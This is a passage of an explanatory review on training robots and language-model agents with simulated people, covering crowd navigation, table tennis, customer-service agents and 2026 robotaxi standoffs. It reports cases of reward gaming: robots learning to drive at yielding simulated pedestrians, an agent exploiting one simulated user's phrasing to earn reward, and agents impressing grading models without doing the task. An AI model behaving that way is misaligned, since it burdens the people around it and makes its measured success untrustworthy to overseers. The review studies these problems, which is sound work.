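But better forecasts would not be enough. Trautman and Krause concluded that neither the individual predictions nor their uncertainty contributes much to freezing. Suppose three people, each 0.5 m wide, walk abreast towards a robot of the same width in a corridor 2.4 m wide. They leave 0.9 m free, but if they are evenly spaced, that space is split into four gaps of 22.5 cm, each too narrow for the robot. Even a perfect forecast of where they would walk without the robot would show no way through. If they moved closer together as the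 robot approached, a gap of up to 0.9 m would open.

Like log replay, the forecast treats people's paths as fixed.

### Predicting the robot and the crowd together

The alternative, described in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2017), is to predict the robot's path jointly with everyone else's. Let $f^R$ be the robot's future path, $f$ the paths of everyone else and $z_{1:t}$ the observations so far. The planner looks for the most probable combination of paths under $P(f^R, f \mid z_{1:t})$. The robot follows its path from that combination until the next observation arrives, and the planner then repeats the search.

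In Trautman and Krause's version, called interacting Gaussian processes, the joint probability combines separate forecasts $f_i$ with an interaction term:

$$P(f^R, f \mid z_{1:t}) \propto \psi(f^R, f)\; P(f^R \mid z_{1:t}) \prod_i P(f_i \mid z_{1:t}).$$

The term $\psi$ is close to 0 if any of the paths come too near each other, and close to 1 otherwise.

Suppose the robot meets one person head-on. Judged by her movements alone, she has a 0.7 probability of holding her course and a 0.3 probability of stepping aside. The robot's forecast of its own action, based on its goal, is 0.9 for going ahead and 0.1 for stopping. Let $\psi$ be 0.01 if the robot goes ahead and she holds her course, and 1 otherwise.

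| Weight of each combination | She holds her course | She steps aside |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes ahead | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.006 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.27 |
| Robot stops | 0.1 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.07 | 0.1 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.03 |

With separate predictions, going ahead has a 70% chance of a collision, so the robot stops. In the joint model, the robot going ahead and the person stepping aside is the most probable combination, with 72% of the total weight.

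If the robot goes ahead, the joint model puts the chance that she steps aside at 98%, up from 30%. Relying on this estimate is risky because the increase comes entirely from the interaction term, so the model would give the same 98% for someone looking at her phone.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) tested joint prediction in 488 runs among real pedestrians in a cafeteria. At densities near one person per square metre, their planner performed about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without a model of cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. A simpler planner that reacts to obstacles over a short horizon failed above 0.55 people per square metre.

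The uncooperative planner was unsafe as well as slow. This fits Trautman's later remark, in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), that planners tend to be either overcautious or overaggressive when they model people and the robot independently. The trial is good evidence that people make room for a robot and that a planner can use this. It does not show whether regular diners would have treated the robot differently after a month of meeting it.

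Joint prediction can also require a huge amount of computing. Trautman calculates that covering the possible joint paths of $n$ agents over $T$ steps takes on the order of $2^{2nT}$ samples, or about $10^{15}$ for five agents and five steps. His method reduces the order to $2^n$, or 32 for five agents. *Frozone* does not assume cooperation and aims to reduce freezing in crowds of up to one person per square metre.

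### The invisible robot

Reinforcement learning moves most of the computation into training, and the trained network can choose an action within milliseconds. But what the robot learns depends on how the simulated people respond to it. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced CrowdNav, a simulator with two settings. In both, the pedestrians follow ORCA, a rule by which each walker makes half of the correction needed to avoid a collision. In the visible setting they avoid the robot as they avoid each other, and in the invisible setting they ignore it.

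Invisible-setting pedestrians are passive co-agents, but unlike in log replay, the simulator generates a new crowd for every episode.

Chen and colleagues considered the visible setting more realistic and used the invisible one as a clean test of how well a robot anticipates people without influencing them. A robot that followed ORCA itself succeeded in 99% of 500 visible tests but 43% of the invisible ones, because the pedestrians no longer made their half of the correction. SARL, one of Chen and colleagues' learned policies, had success rates of 99% and 100% in the two settings.

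Liu, Chang and colleagues (2020) also used the invisible setting for training in *Decentralized Structural-RNN for Robot Crowd Navigation with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explaining that it stops the robot from learning an extremely aggressive policy that forces everyone to yield. Their robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 20 for a collision, plus a small reward for each step towards the goal and a small penalty for coming within 25 cm of anyone. There is no penalty for making a person stop or turn, so if simulated people always move aside in time, the robot can get nearly the full reward by driving straight at them.

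In *SoNIC*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a similar reason: an invisible robot cannot exploit people's avoidance. The same group's follow-up, *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), describes it as common practice to train with people who do not actively avoid the robot.

### What a yielding crowd costs the people in it

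The concern about aggressive robots has some experimental support. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof, 2020) measured how long both the robot and the simulated people took to reach their goals. Each test had one robot and five ORCA pedestrians.

| Robot | Robot's travel time (s) | People's average travel time (s) |
|---|---|---|
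| Invisible to people | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| SARL, visible | 10.6 | 10.7 |
| Rewarded for human empowerment, visible | 10.9 | 9.1 |

SARL arrived 0.9 seconds sooner than the invisible robot, but each person took 1.6 seconds longer, a total of 8 seconds for the five people. According to van der Heiden and colleagues, SARL had learned that people would avoid it. Its collision rate was only 0.2%, so a test that counted only collisions would not have revealed these delays.

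The third robot also trained among people who avoided it, but with a different reward. Three-quarters of the weight went to human empowerment, a measure of how much a person's choices affect what happens to her next. If $z_t$ describes a person's surroundings and $u_t$ her action, her empowerment is

$$\varepsilon(z_t) = \max_{\omega} I(z_{t+1};\, u_t \mid z_t),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that her next situation reveals about the action she took, and $\omega$ is her way of choosing actions. Someone who can step in any of four directions, each with a distinct result, has an empowerment of 2 bits. If the robot blocks two of the directions, she has 1 bit left.

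Simulated people near this robot were as quick as those who could not see a robot, and the robot was only 0.3 seconds slower than SARL. So a developer can also prevent pushing by keeping the yielding crowd and penalizing the robot for the inconvenience it causes. But the simulated people still followed a fixed rule. Thirty participants also each steered one simulated person past the robots, and van der Heiden and colleagues report that the participants considered the empowerment robot more social than the alternatives.

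### The cross-test in SoNIC

SoNIC compares the two training settings directly. A robot has 50 seconds to cross a 12 m by 12 m area containing 20 people and reach a goal 8 to 12 m away. The pedestrians follow ORCA, and some suddenly change their destinations.

SoNIC predicts each person's position for the next five steps and surrounds each prediction with a circle that reflects recent errors. After each step, the software updates the radius $\hat\delta$:

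$$\hat\delta \leftarrow \hat\delta + \lambda\,(\text{err} - \alpha),$$

where $\lambda$ is a learning rate and err is 1 if the person turned up outside the circle and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a miss widens the circle by 9 cm and a hit narrows it by 1 cm. The radius therefore stays level on average when one prediction in ten misses. SoNIC runs three such estimators at different learning rates. Training then limits how far the robot may intrude into the space around people and into the circles for the first two predictions.

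Yao and colleagues trained this system three times in each of the two settings, then tested every policy with 1,250 runs in each setting. The table gives success rates, with collision rates in brackets.

| Simulated people in the test | Robot trained with people who ignore it | Robot trained with people who avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the robot | 96.93% (2.93%) | 50.48% (49.52%) |
| Avoid the robot | 99.92% (0.08%) | 99.07% (0.93%) |

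Both kinds of policy did worse when the crowd ignored the robot, one by 3 percentage points and the other by 49. The 2025 follow-up repeats these figures, so it reports the same experiment rather than a replication.

The policies trained in the invisible setting also collided less often in the crowd that avoided them, with about 3 collisions in 3,750 runs, compared with 35 for policies trained with yielding people. This difference is uncertain because collisions were rare and the rate for policies trained with yielding people varied between training runs by almost as much as the gap.

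### Why passive people produced the safer robot

Neither group of policies trained with people who learn, and the two groups made different wrong assumptions about people. A robot that expects no one to move out of its way is still safe when people do, because their avoidance only gives it more space, but a robot that expects people to move collides when they don't. In Waymax, training with replayed traffic had the same advantage over training with cars that brake.

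The amount of practice may matter too. In a crowd that ignores it, the robot has to resolve every conflict alone, but when simulated people resolve most conflicts themselves, it seldom gets close to a collision and has few chances to learn how to escape one.

Real crowds contain both people who avoid the robot and people who ignore it, such as the pedestrians looking at their phones whom Yao and colleagues mention. If the whole crowd ignored the robot in one run out of ten and avoided it in the rest, the figures in the table would give success rates of 99.6% for training in the invisible setting and 94.2% for training in the visible one. The cross-test did not include crowds in which only a few individuals ignore the robot, and those could give different results.

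The result seems to contradict the cafeteria trial, where a model of cooperation made the robot safer. Density probably explains much of the difference. Twenty people in 144 m² is 0.14 people per square metre, and Trautman and colleagues tested their planner at around seven times that density. At the lower density, the robot can usually go around people, and it does. Its paths averaged 24 m, at least twice the straight-line distance to the goal, and it ran out of time in only 0.13% of runs. In the corridor, three people abreast block the way, and a robot that expects no one to move aside would have to wait or retreat.

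Yao and colleagues also ran the policy on a real robot on an outdoor terrace, where it navigated sparse and dense groups. They describe individual runs but give no success rates, so the trial does not establish how well the policy handles high densities.

### What the cross-test leaves out

The cross-test results include only successes and collisions, so they don't show how much time each policy took in a yielding crowd or how much it delayed the people there. In the main invisible-setting tests, SoNIC's successful runs took 17.5 seconds on average, compared with 12.9 seconds for the same network without the circles or the limit on intrusions. Relaxing the limit in another test cut the average time from 18.5 to 13.0 seconds but lowered the success rate from 97.0% to 93.8%.

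Training in the invisible setting also does not reliably prepare a robot for new behaviour. Yao and colleagues tested three changes in how people walked, with people still ignoring the robot. The success rate fell from 96.9% to 87.2% when 20% of the people walked at up to 2 m/s, faster than anyone in training, and to 94.1% when people walked in tight groups. It rose to 99.0% when the social force model, which treats people as if they attract and repel each other, replaced ORCA.

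A robot may also meet people who are harder to handle than those who ignore it. Some may step in front of it to see whether it will stop, as some of the Overcooked players did with their partners. The widening circles would help the robot detect that these people are hard to predict, but it has not trained with anyone whose movements depend on its own.

Another problem is that people may form habits around the robots. If a hospital buys robots trained in the invisible setting, staff who find that the robots always go round them will have less reason to make room, and after some months the corridors may resemble the simulator. The policy would then be performatively stable, like that of the robot that waits at the doorway, but a policy of making small, clear requests for space might serve everyone better once people were used to it.

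### i-Sim2Real: updating the model of the person

A more realistic model of people would help, but people's behaviour around a robot depends on the robot. Abeyruwan, Graesser and colleagues (2022), in *i-Sim2Real*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because training a robot in simulation requires examples of people interacting with it, and collecting useful examples requires a robot that can already interact with people.

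They tackled the problem with cooperative table tennis, in which a person and an industrial robot arm try to keep a rally going for as long as possible. Their procedure is a loop:

1. Record a player hitting balls across the table with no robot present, and fit a model to the shots.
2. Train the robot in simulation to return balls drawn from the model.
3. Continue the training on the real table while the same player rallies with the robot.
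4. Add the player's new shots to the recordings, refit the model and go back to step 2.

Each robot went through three rounds of simulation and real play. The model of the player consists of only 16 numbers: the lowest and highest values of the ball's starting position and velocity in three dimensions, and of its landing point in two. The simulator draws each ball uniformly from these ranges, independently of the previous one, and an episode ends after a single return. The player is therefore a passive co-agent within a round of simulation. Any adaptation by the real player reaches the simulator only when the researchers refit the model.

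Five non-professional players took part, four of whom co-wrote the study. Each trained one robot with the full loop and another with a baseline method. The baseline used only the first model of the player but included the same amount of practice on the real table. Each player then rallied 50 times with each robot, in random order and without knowing which was which. Rally length is the total number of hits by both sides.

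The robots trained with the full loop averaged 22 hits per rally, and the longest rally reached 150. Rallies were about 70% longer than with the baseline for the two beginners, and about 175% longer for the two intermediate players. The baseline did much better for the one advanced player. Abeyruwan and colleagues could not explain this result, and they had time for only one training run per method and player. The average over all five players was only about 9% higher with the full loop, because the more skilled players' long rallies dominate the average.

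A third robot trained in simulation with the loop's final model of the player, then had only 35% of the usual practice on the real table. It did about as well with beginners and intermediate players as the robot from the full loop. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the better model of the player, and little from the extra rounds of simulation. Rallies became noticeably shorter each time a robot returned from simulation, and recovered after more practice on the real table.

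The loop also helped with unfamiliar partners. When two other players tested each robot, robots from the full loop kept about 70% of their performance on average, while the baseline robots kept about 30%. The advanced player's robots showed the same pattern.

The loop's benefit may have come mainly from practice with a broader range of balls, which is also Abeyruwan and colleagues' explanation for the results with new players. Tracking a person who was adapting to the robot may have mattered less. The range of shots did change a great deal after players first met the robot. But new shots were added to the old ones, and the model used the extremes of the combined set, so apart from the removal of outliers its ranges could only widen. If a player settled into a narrower style, the ranges would stay almost the same.

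The players were learning too. Abeyruwan and colleagues ran the main comparison at the end of training, when they expected most of that learning to be over. This makes the comparison between robots fairer, but the study does not measure how well a robot copes while its partner is still changing.

They suggest using the same loop for a robot in a busy hallway: record people without the robot, train the robot, deploy it, record how people respond, and repeat. They expect the robot and people to end up adapted to each other. Table tennis is a favourable case because the player and the robot share the goal of keeping the rally going. In a hallway, their goals may conflict, because each may do better if the other gives way.

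### Adapting to one person over repeated encounters

Some researchers build the person's adaptation into the robot's planning. In 2016 Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues modelled a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The two may choose different ways to turn the table, and the person may not know that the robot's way is better. In the model, she remembers only the recent past, and when their choices differ, she switches to the robot's way with probability $\alpha$, her adaptability. The robot must infer $\alpha$ from her responses.

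A simplified version shows why $\alpha$ matters. Suppose they carry ten tables. Each table earns 3 if both do it the robot's way, 1 if both do it hers and 0 if they disagree. If the robot gives in from the start, it earns 10. If it insists, it earns on average

$$3\Big(10 - \frac{1-(1-\alpha)^{10}}{\alpha}\Big).$$

This comes to 24 with $\alpha = 0.5$, so the robot should insist, but only about 6 with $\alpha = 0.05$, so it should give in. A sensible policy is to insist at first and give in if she shows no sign of changing.

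This approach allows for people who change because of the robot, which neither CrowdNav setting does. But $\alpha$ itself stays fixed, like the air-hockey arm's rule for changing its aim. Someone who noticed that the robot gives in to stubborn partners could start acting stubborn, and the robot would mistake this for low adaptability.

The method also relies on repeated encounters with the same person. A hallway robot meets hundreds of people for a few seconds each, which is too short to estimate how adaptable each person is. The people who pass it every day have a much easier task because they only need to learn one robot's habits.

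## Language-model agents trained with simulated users

Like the hallway robot, a customer-service agent built on a language model depends on what a person does next. Practice with real customers is slow and expensive, so developers often train the agent by reinforcement learning in conversation with a second language model that plays the customer. The second model receives a description of what the customer wants and writes the customer's messages. Its weights usually stay fixed, so only the agent learns.

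Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, treat the user as the environment's transition function. Let $z$ be the user's goal, $o_t$ the conversation up to the user's latest message and $a_t$ the agent's reply. The next user message is then a draw from a fixed distribution:

$$u_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid z, o_t, a_t).$$

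The agent never sees $z$ and has to infer it from the conversation. Because $P$ is fixed during training, the simulated user is a reactive co-agent, like an IDM car or an ORCA pedestrian.

### Users who are too helpful

Developers train language models to be helpful assistants, and the models tend to stay helpful when they play customers, making clear requests and giving complete answers. Real customers can be vague, impatient or unwilling to explain themselves.

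In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested one agent, GPT-5.5, with different users on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and between 82.4% and 84.4% when leading commercial models played the user. When two small pretrained models played the user, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real people.

### Training reward rises while test scores fall

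An agent can also overfit to one simulated user, as Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *LOGIGEN*. Their system generates customer-service tasks, each with a database and a target state that the agent should bring it to. If $D_0$ is the number of differences from the target at the start and $D_t$ the number after step $t$, the agent's progress is

$$P_t = 1 - \frac{\min(D_t, D_0)}{D_0},$$

apart from a small constant. The agent earns the change in progress at each step and pays a penalty for breaking the company's rules. If the database starts with ten differences and one action leaves six, the reward is 0.4. This rules out one common kind of cheating, in which an agent learns to impress a grading model without doing the task.

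Zeng and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter model twice, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user both times. They changed only the user's temperature, which controls how often a language model departs from its most likely wording. If $p(i)$ is the probability of word $i$ at temperature 1, the probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_T(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/T}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose two words have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.1, the first has a probability of 98%, so the simulated user says nearly the same thing every time.

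The agent trained with the low-temperature user earned more reward, and sooner. But when GPT-4.1 played the user on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, that agent's score peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high throughout when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user. With GPT-4.1, the score of the agent trained with the more varied user held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the other agent's. Zeng and colleagues plot these scores but give no exact values for the two runs.

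They suspect that the first agent learned phrasings that drew extra hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. An agent might find that a certain question always makes the simulated customer list every requirement at once, then rely on it with customers who just answer "no".

The experiment also affects how to read LOGIGEN's main result, because DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user in both training and testing. After full training at temperature 1, the 32-billion-parameter agent scored 79.5% overall, up from 40.7% before training, with 85.1% on retail tasks, 64.7% on airline tasks and 88.6% on telecom tasks. These scores resemble a Hanabi agent's score with its own partner. The GPT-4.1 test is a kind of cross-play, but it also used a simulated user, not a person.

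Developers have tried three remedies: a more realistic user that stays fixed, a more varied set of users, and a user that changes during training.

### A more realistic fixed user

Suh and colleagues tested the first remedy in an experiment that varied only the simulated user. They trained small assistants, with 3 billion parameters, for general conversation. Two language models, given the user's goal, graded each conversation from 0 to 10. The researchers trained some assistants with a language model told to role-play a user, and another with the same model after fine-tuning it on messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.

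Training with the role-playing user raised the reward, but in a study with 283 participants, people preferred the resulting assistant to the original 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance given the margin of error of 4.2 points. They preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user to the original 58.1% of the time, and to the one trained with the role-playing user 57.3% of the time.

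Suh and colleagues tried to improve the role-playing user and compared the resulting assistants on WildBench. In this benchmark, the assistant writes the next reply in each of 1,024 real conversations, and the reply is checked against a list of about 11 requirements.

| User in training | Requirements met | Win rate over the original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-play with real opening messages | 56.6% | 59.9% |
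| Role-play with personas, such as an impatient user | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% |

WildBench probably overstates the benefit of training with the fine-tuned simulated user, because its conversations also come from WildChat, though from a part that Suh and colleagues did not train on. The win rate fell from 68.4% on WildBench to 58.1% with people. The gains were largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing, where success depends on finding out what the user wants, and there was no significant difference in mathematics or coding.

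A 32-billion-parameter simulated user that role-played personas gave a win rate of 63.3%, about the same as a smaller one. With fine-tuned simulated users, however, the win rate rose from 68.4% at 14 billion parameters to 75.0% at 32 billion.

The assistants trained with role-playing users also did much worse with the fine-tuned user, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user coped well with role-playing users. SoNIC's robots showed the same asymmetry, since training with the less accommodating crowd carried over to the more accommodating one.

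Besides being more realistic, a simulated user trained on real messages may also be more varied than a role-playing model, since Suh and colleagues describe role-playing models as nearly deterministic and people as highly unpredictable. But its habits are those of people talking to GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, because the WildChat messages it learned from date from April 2023 to May 2024. As people get used to newer assistants, the model will need retraining on new conversations, much as i-Sim2Real refits its model of a table-tennis player.

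Phan and colleagues first trained MIMESIS, a more elaborate user model, on human conversations, including some in which users had explained why they sent each message and how they felt about the reply. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 awkward habits of real users, such as changing their requirements, hiding their criteria and refusing to clarify. The habits had to fit the facts of the task, so a simulated customer could withhold an order number only if she had one.

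They froze this user model and trained an agent with it, then trained another agent with GPT-5.5 as the user. Across eight environments, the first agent did better with all nine user models that neither agent had encountered in training. These nine results are not fully independent, because the same two agents produced all of them and one unusually good training run could have decided every comparison. The finding agrees with Suh and colleagues' result, but it comes only from simulated users.

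Phan and colleagues further improved the agent's performance with all nine test users by using the simulated user's private reasoning, which no real customer would supply. During training, MIMESIS writes out the user's thoughts before each message. A coach uses these thoughts and the user's next message to write short notes on what the agent missed, and the notes guide the agent's training word by word. After training, the agent receives only the conversation.

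### A more varied set of users

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) searches for variety automatically. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program that generates personas, which are instructions about how a simulated customer should communicate. The customer's goal stays the same, but one persona may answer in two words and another may doubt whatever the agent proposes. Each version of the program receives the score

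$$M = \lambda_h \bar{P} + \lambda_b \bar{B}, \qquad \lambda_h + \lambda_b = 1.$$

$\bar P$ is the average probability a classifier assigns to a conversation having involved a real person, based on 19 features such as message length and how often the user pushes back. $\bar B$ measures how well the personas together cover the range of real users. Without $\bar B$, the program could settle on behaviour that the classifier rates as human but that no real customer shows.

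Human judges mistook these simulated users for people 80.4% of the time, almost twice as often as the standard ones. Agents fine-tuned on conversations with them completed 23% more tasks with live participants than the standard baselines did. The search for personas ends before the agent trains, so the agent is again learning with a frozen population. Because the search rewards realism as well as variety, the gain with live participants may not come from variety alone.

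Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing the effect of variety by itself in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*. They argue that a language model playing a user mostly gives one kind of reply, so the agent learns narrow strategies that exploit it. To vary the replies, they have the model write out a distribution of possible responses and then sample from it. This raised success in tests with unfamiliar partners by up to 9% over training with a single ordinary simulator.

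### Users who change during training

Yu and colleagues also trained the agent with a population of simulated users that learned at the same time, and the gain rose to as much as 14%. They report a similar gain with real people. These results are encouraging for co-training, but the population was more varied than a single frozen user, and it also learned. To separate the two effects, it would have to be compared with an equally large frozen population. Frozen pools of partners had already worked well with people in Overcooked, so variety alone may explain some of the gain.

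In *EAU* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent, Claude Code, monitors the main agent's conversations and statistics during training. It can revise the simulated user, the rewards and the training settings without stopping the run, but it can make a task harder only once the recent success rate in training reaches 80%.

In each conversation, the simulated user is a rule-based program with probability $\epsilon$ and a language model otherwise. The program's explicit rules make it easy to edit. One setting controls how many facts the user reveals per reply, and another controls how often it volunteers information.

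EAU was tested only with simulated users. Its main results come from ColBench, where the agent writes a Python function from an incomplete description and can question a simulated colleague who knows the reference solution. With a 4-billion-parameter model, EAU reached a success rate of 60.0%, against 43.9% for the best earlier method and 20.0% for the same learning algorithm in an unchanging set-up. On τ²-bench, it raised the average from 18.5% to 21.5%.

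Cai and colleagues did not test EAU with only the changes to the user removed, so the benefit of those changes is unknown. The nearest test removed both the rule-based user and the detailed instructions for intervening during a run, leaving a coding agent with only a general request to improve training. Success fell to 20.7%, but either removal could have caused the drop. In another test, which kept the user fixed throughout, success was 20.0% with the language model as the user, 17.7% with the rule-based user and 21.3% with an even mixture. These differences are within the variation between evaluations, so mixing the two kinds of user explains almost none of the rise to 60.0%.

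Records from two ColBench runs also make an evolving user seem an unlikely explanation. When the coding agent let the user reveal three facts per reply instead of one, the user gave away the reference solution. When the user volunteered information more often, one measure of success rose, but the agent's rate of asking questions fell from 40% to 26%. The coding agent reversed both changes, and the mixture stayed at $\epsilon = 0.5$ throughout. The coding agent also fixed a faulty counter that had deadlocked 41% of episodes. Repairs like this may have contributed more than any change in the user's behaviour.

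### Comparing the results with people

All three remedies now have some support from tests with people, but they cannot be ranked from these results. Suh and colleagues measured which assistant people preferred, while *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* measured completed tasks, and each study used a different baseline. The evidence is clearest for the realistic fixed user, because Suh and colleagues changed only the simulated user in training. LOGIGEN's comparison of temperatures and EAU's changing user have no results from tests with people.

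If a customer discovers that an agent grants a refund after the third complaint, she can complain three times next month and tell her friends to do the same. A frozen user model starts every conversation without that knowledge. EAU's user can change between conversations, but only to help the agent learn, not to get a refund. The simulated users that Yu and colleagues train could in principle learn to exploit the agent this way.

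## Deployed systems: robotaxi standoffs and pricing programs

Robotaxis pass the same commuters, delivery drivers and police officers week after week. If their policies fail among people who adapt, the failures should appear on the street, but tracing a failure back to training is hard. An investigator would need to know what the car's sensors detected, which hand-written rules limited its choices, whether a remote operator took part, and how the other drivers in the simulator behaved. For most incidents, the public has only a bystander's video and perhaps a short company statement.

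News outlets reported three cases in 2026 in which a driverless car had trouble with other vehicles that could respond to it. No source establishes that training with passive partners caused any of them.

### Two Waymos in Miami Beach

ABC News shared a 21-second video of two Waymo cars stopped at an intersection in Miami Beach while traffic built up behind one of them. The standoff ended when one car turned right. Miami New Times could not establish when the standoff happened and got no immediate reply from Waymo.

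The cars presumably ran the same software, so neither had met an unfamiliar kind of driver. Two copies of one policy can each wait for the other, like the simulated cars that brake for each other. But the video would look the same if a car was following a rule to stay in place until the junction was clear, had a sensor error, or was waiting for delayed help from a remote operator. An expert writing for Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, reports not knowing what a Waymo does while it waits for that help. The filmed part of the wait was also short enough that two polite human drivers might have done the same.

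A similar video from San Francisco in December 2025 showed three Waymos blocking a dead-end street, two of them nose to nose. Waymo said that two of the cars had bumped while making multi-point turns, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Robotaxis Trigger Traffic Jam on San Francisco Street*. The blockage was therefore at least partly the result of a minor collision, though it looked like a failure to negotiate.

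### Three companies' cars in Austin

On October 25, 2026, a Waymo, a Tesla Cybercab and a robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox blocked one another on a narrow street in Austin. 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs "Fight" for Position on Busy Street* notes that a Formula 1 race had brought extra robotaxis onto the roads that weekend.

World Journal's *誰會讓路？* ("Who will give way?") gives the fullest description of the video. Parked cars lined both sides of the street, and one was in the Cybercab's way. The Waymo had taken the middle of the road, where it met the oncoming Zoox. The Zoox backed up little by little until a parked vehicle behind it blocked it. The Waymo followed closely, although it seemed to have enough space to steer past. The video ends before the street clears.

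*无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user-uploaded item on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, says that the Cybercab was the one that reversed. World Journal's version is more detailed and probably more reliable. Both accounts say the Waymo kept advancing, so this differs from the case in the doorway game where both robots wait.

One viewer guessed that the Waymo had mistaken the front of the box-shaped Zoox for its back and was following it. A rule about keeping clear of parked cars could also have kept a car from using a gap that looked wide enough on video. Remote operators may have been slow to respond, though that would explain a stationary car better than one that kept moving. It was also unusual for three companies' cars to meet in one narrow street. A policy trained among drivers who always back up might keep advancing too, but the video isn't enough to distinguish this explanation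 from the others. The news reports do not say how any of the three companies trained its cars.

Robotaxi companies in Austin develop their driving software separately, so encounters between their cars are an unplanned cross-play test. If every company doubled its fleet on the same streets, encounters between robotaxis would roughly quadruple.

Some of these encounters go well. Infobae's *En video* (2026) describes footage that Tesla released with a safety report, in which one Tesla robotaxi stops completely while a Waymo makes a wide right turn into part of its lane, and another brakes for a car from the developer Avride. Tesla chose these clips to show its cars at their best, and bystanders mostly post videos of cars in trouble, so neither source gives a fair estimate of how often robotaxis block one another.

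A jam can also start with a driving error rather than a failed negotiation. Alvarez (2026), in *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin*, describes a standoff that began when a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane.

### A police traffic break on Interstate 280

On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol officers held back traffic on a San Francisco freeway to clear debris, a routine procedure called a traffic break. A driverless Waymo edged towards an opening near the patrol cars and then hesitated, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. One officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo dropped back into line.

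Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that the Highway Patrol confirmed several officers had used their cars to block the Waymo, and said it had not communicated with the company about the incident. Some accounts, such as Jalopnik's *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By*, make the manoeuvre sound more reckless by describing the car as speeding past the police. However, Richman's *San Francisco Waymo Tries to Pass CHP Cars Holding Back Freeway Traffic* points out that one widely shared copy of the video is labelled as sped up.

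A replayed driver never closes a gap because a car is heading for it, as the officer did here. But the Waymo responded safely by falling back. Its mistake came earlier, when it treated the space beside the patrol cars as a way through. The software may have failed to recognise the traffic break or given it too little weight. Such scenes are rare, so the car may have had little practice with them. A remote operator might have approved the attempt, though nothing in the reports suggests it. Remote staff do sometimes make such mistakes. In at least one case, an operator told a Waymo to pass a stopped school bus, according to a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *More robotaxi safety issues*.

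Another possibility is a deliberate change in driving style. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that by late 2025 Waymo's cars would cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. The same readiness to go round stopped vehicles is dangerous when the vehicle is a police car.

Five days after the traffic break, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The main reason was that they kept entering construction zones, as three had done on November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The department also cited the traffic break. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road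 situations, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The conditions don't cover how Waymo trained the cars.

In its June recall filing, Waymo attributed earlier construction-zone incidents to its cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both, according to the extract in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Neither cause involves another driver's response. The filing predates the traffic break, so it does not explain that incident.

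### What Waymo discloses about its simulated traffic

Waymo's public statements conflict with the simplest version of the training explanation, in which its cars practise only among recorded road users. Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021) already described simulated road users that react to changes around them. The company also wanted them to cover the full range of human behaviour. In its example, a simulated tailgating driver usually brakes in time, but is sometimes distracted and doesn't.

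Waymo (2026) has since been more explicit about replay, calling it insufficient in an August post because the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". In the company's newer simulations, the surrounding traffic responds when its car swerves or brakes, which Waymo says makes reinforcement learning possible. Waymo calls replay open-loop simulation, although one of nuPlan's closed-loop modes uses replay.

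Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) states that the company uses a closed-loop simulator for both training and testing. *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, by Waymo researchers, fine-tunes models that imitate road users by reinforcement learning in simulation, which lowers their collision rate. It also tests how well the models can be used to evaluate a planner. The paper does not establish which traffic models Waymo uses to train its commercial cars.

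Waymo (2026) introduced its newest simulator, the World Model, in a February post. It generates camera and laser-sensor data for imagined scenes. Engineers can set how other road users behave, and can replay a real encounter to check whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. The answer depends on how the other driver would have responded, which policy regret takes into account and external regret ignores. Waymo does not explain in the post how it trains the simulated road users.

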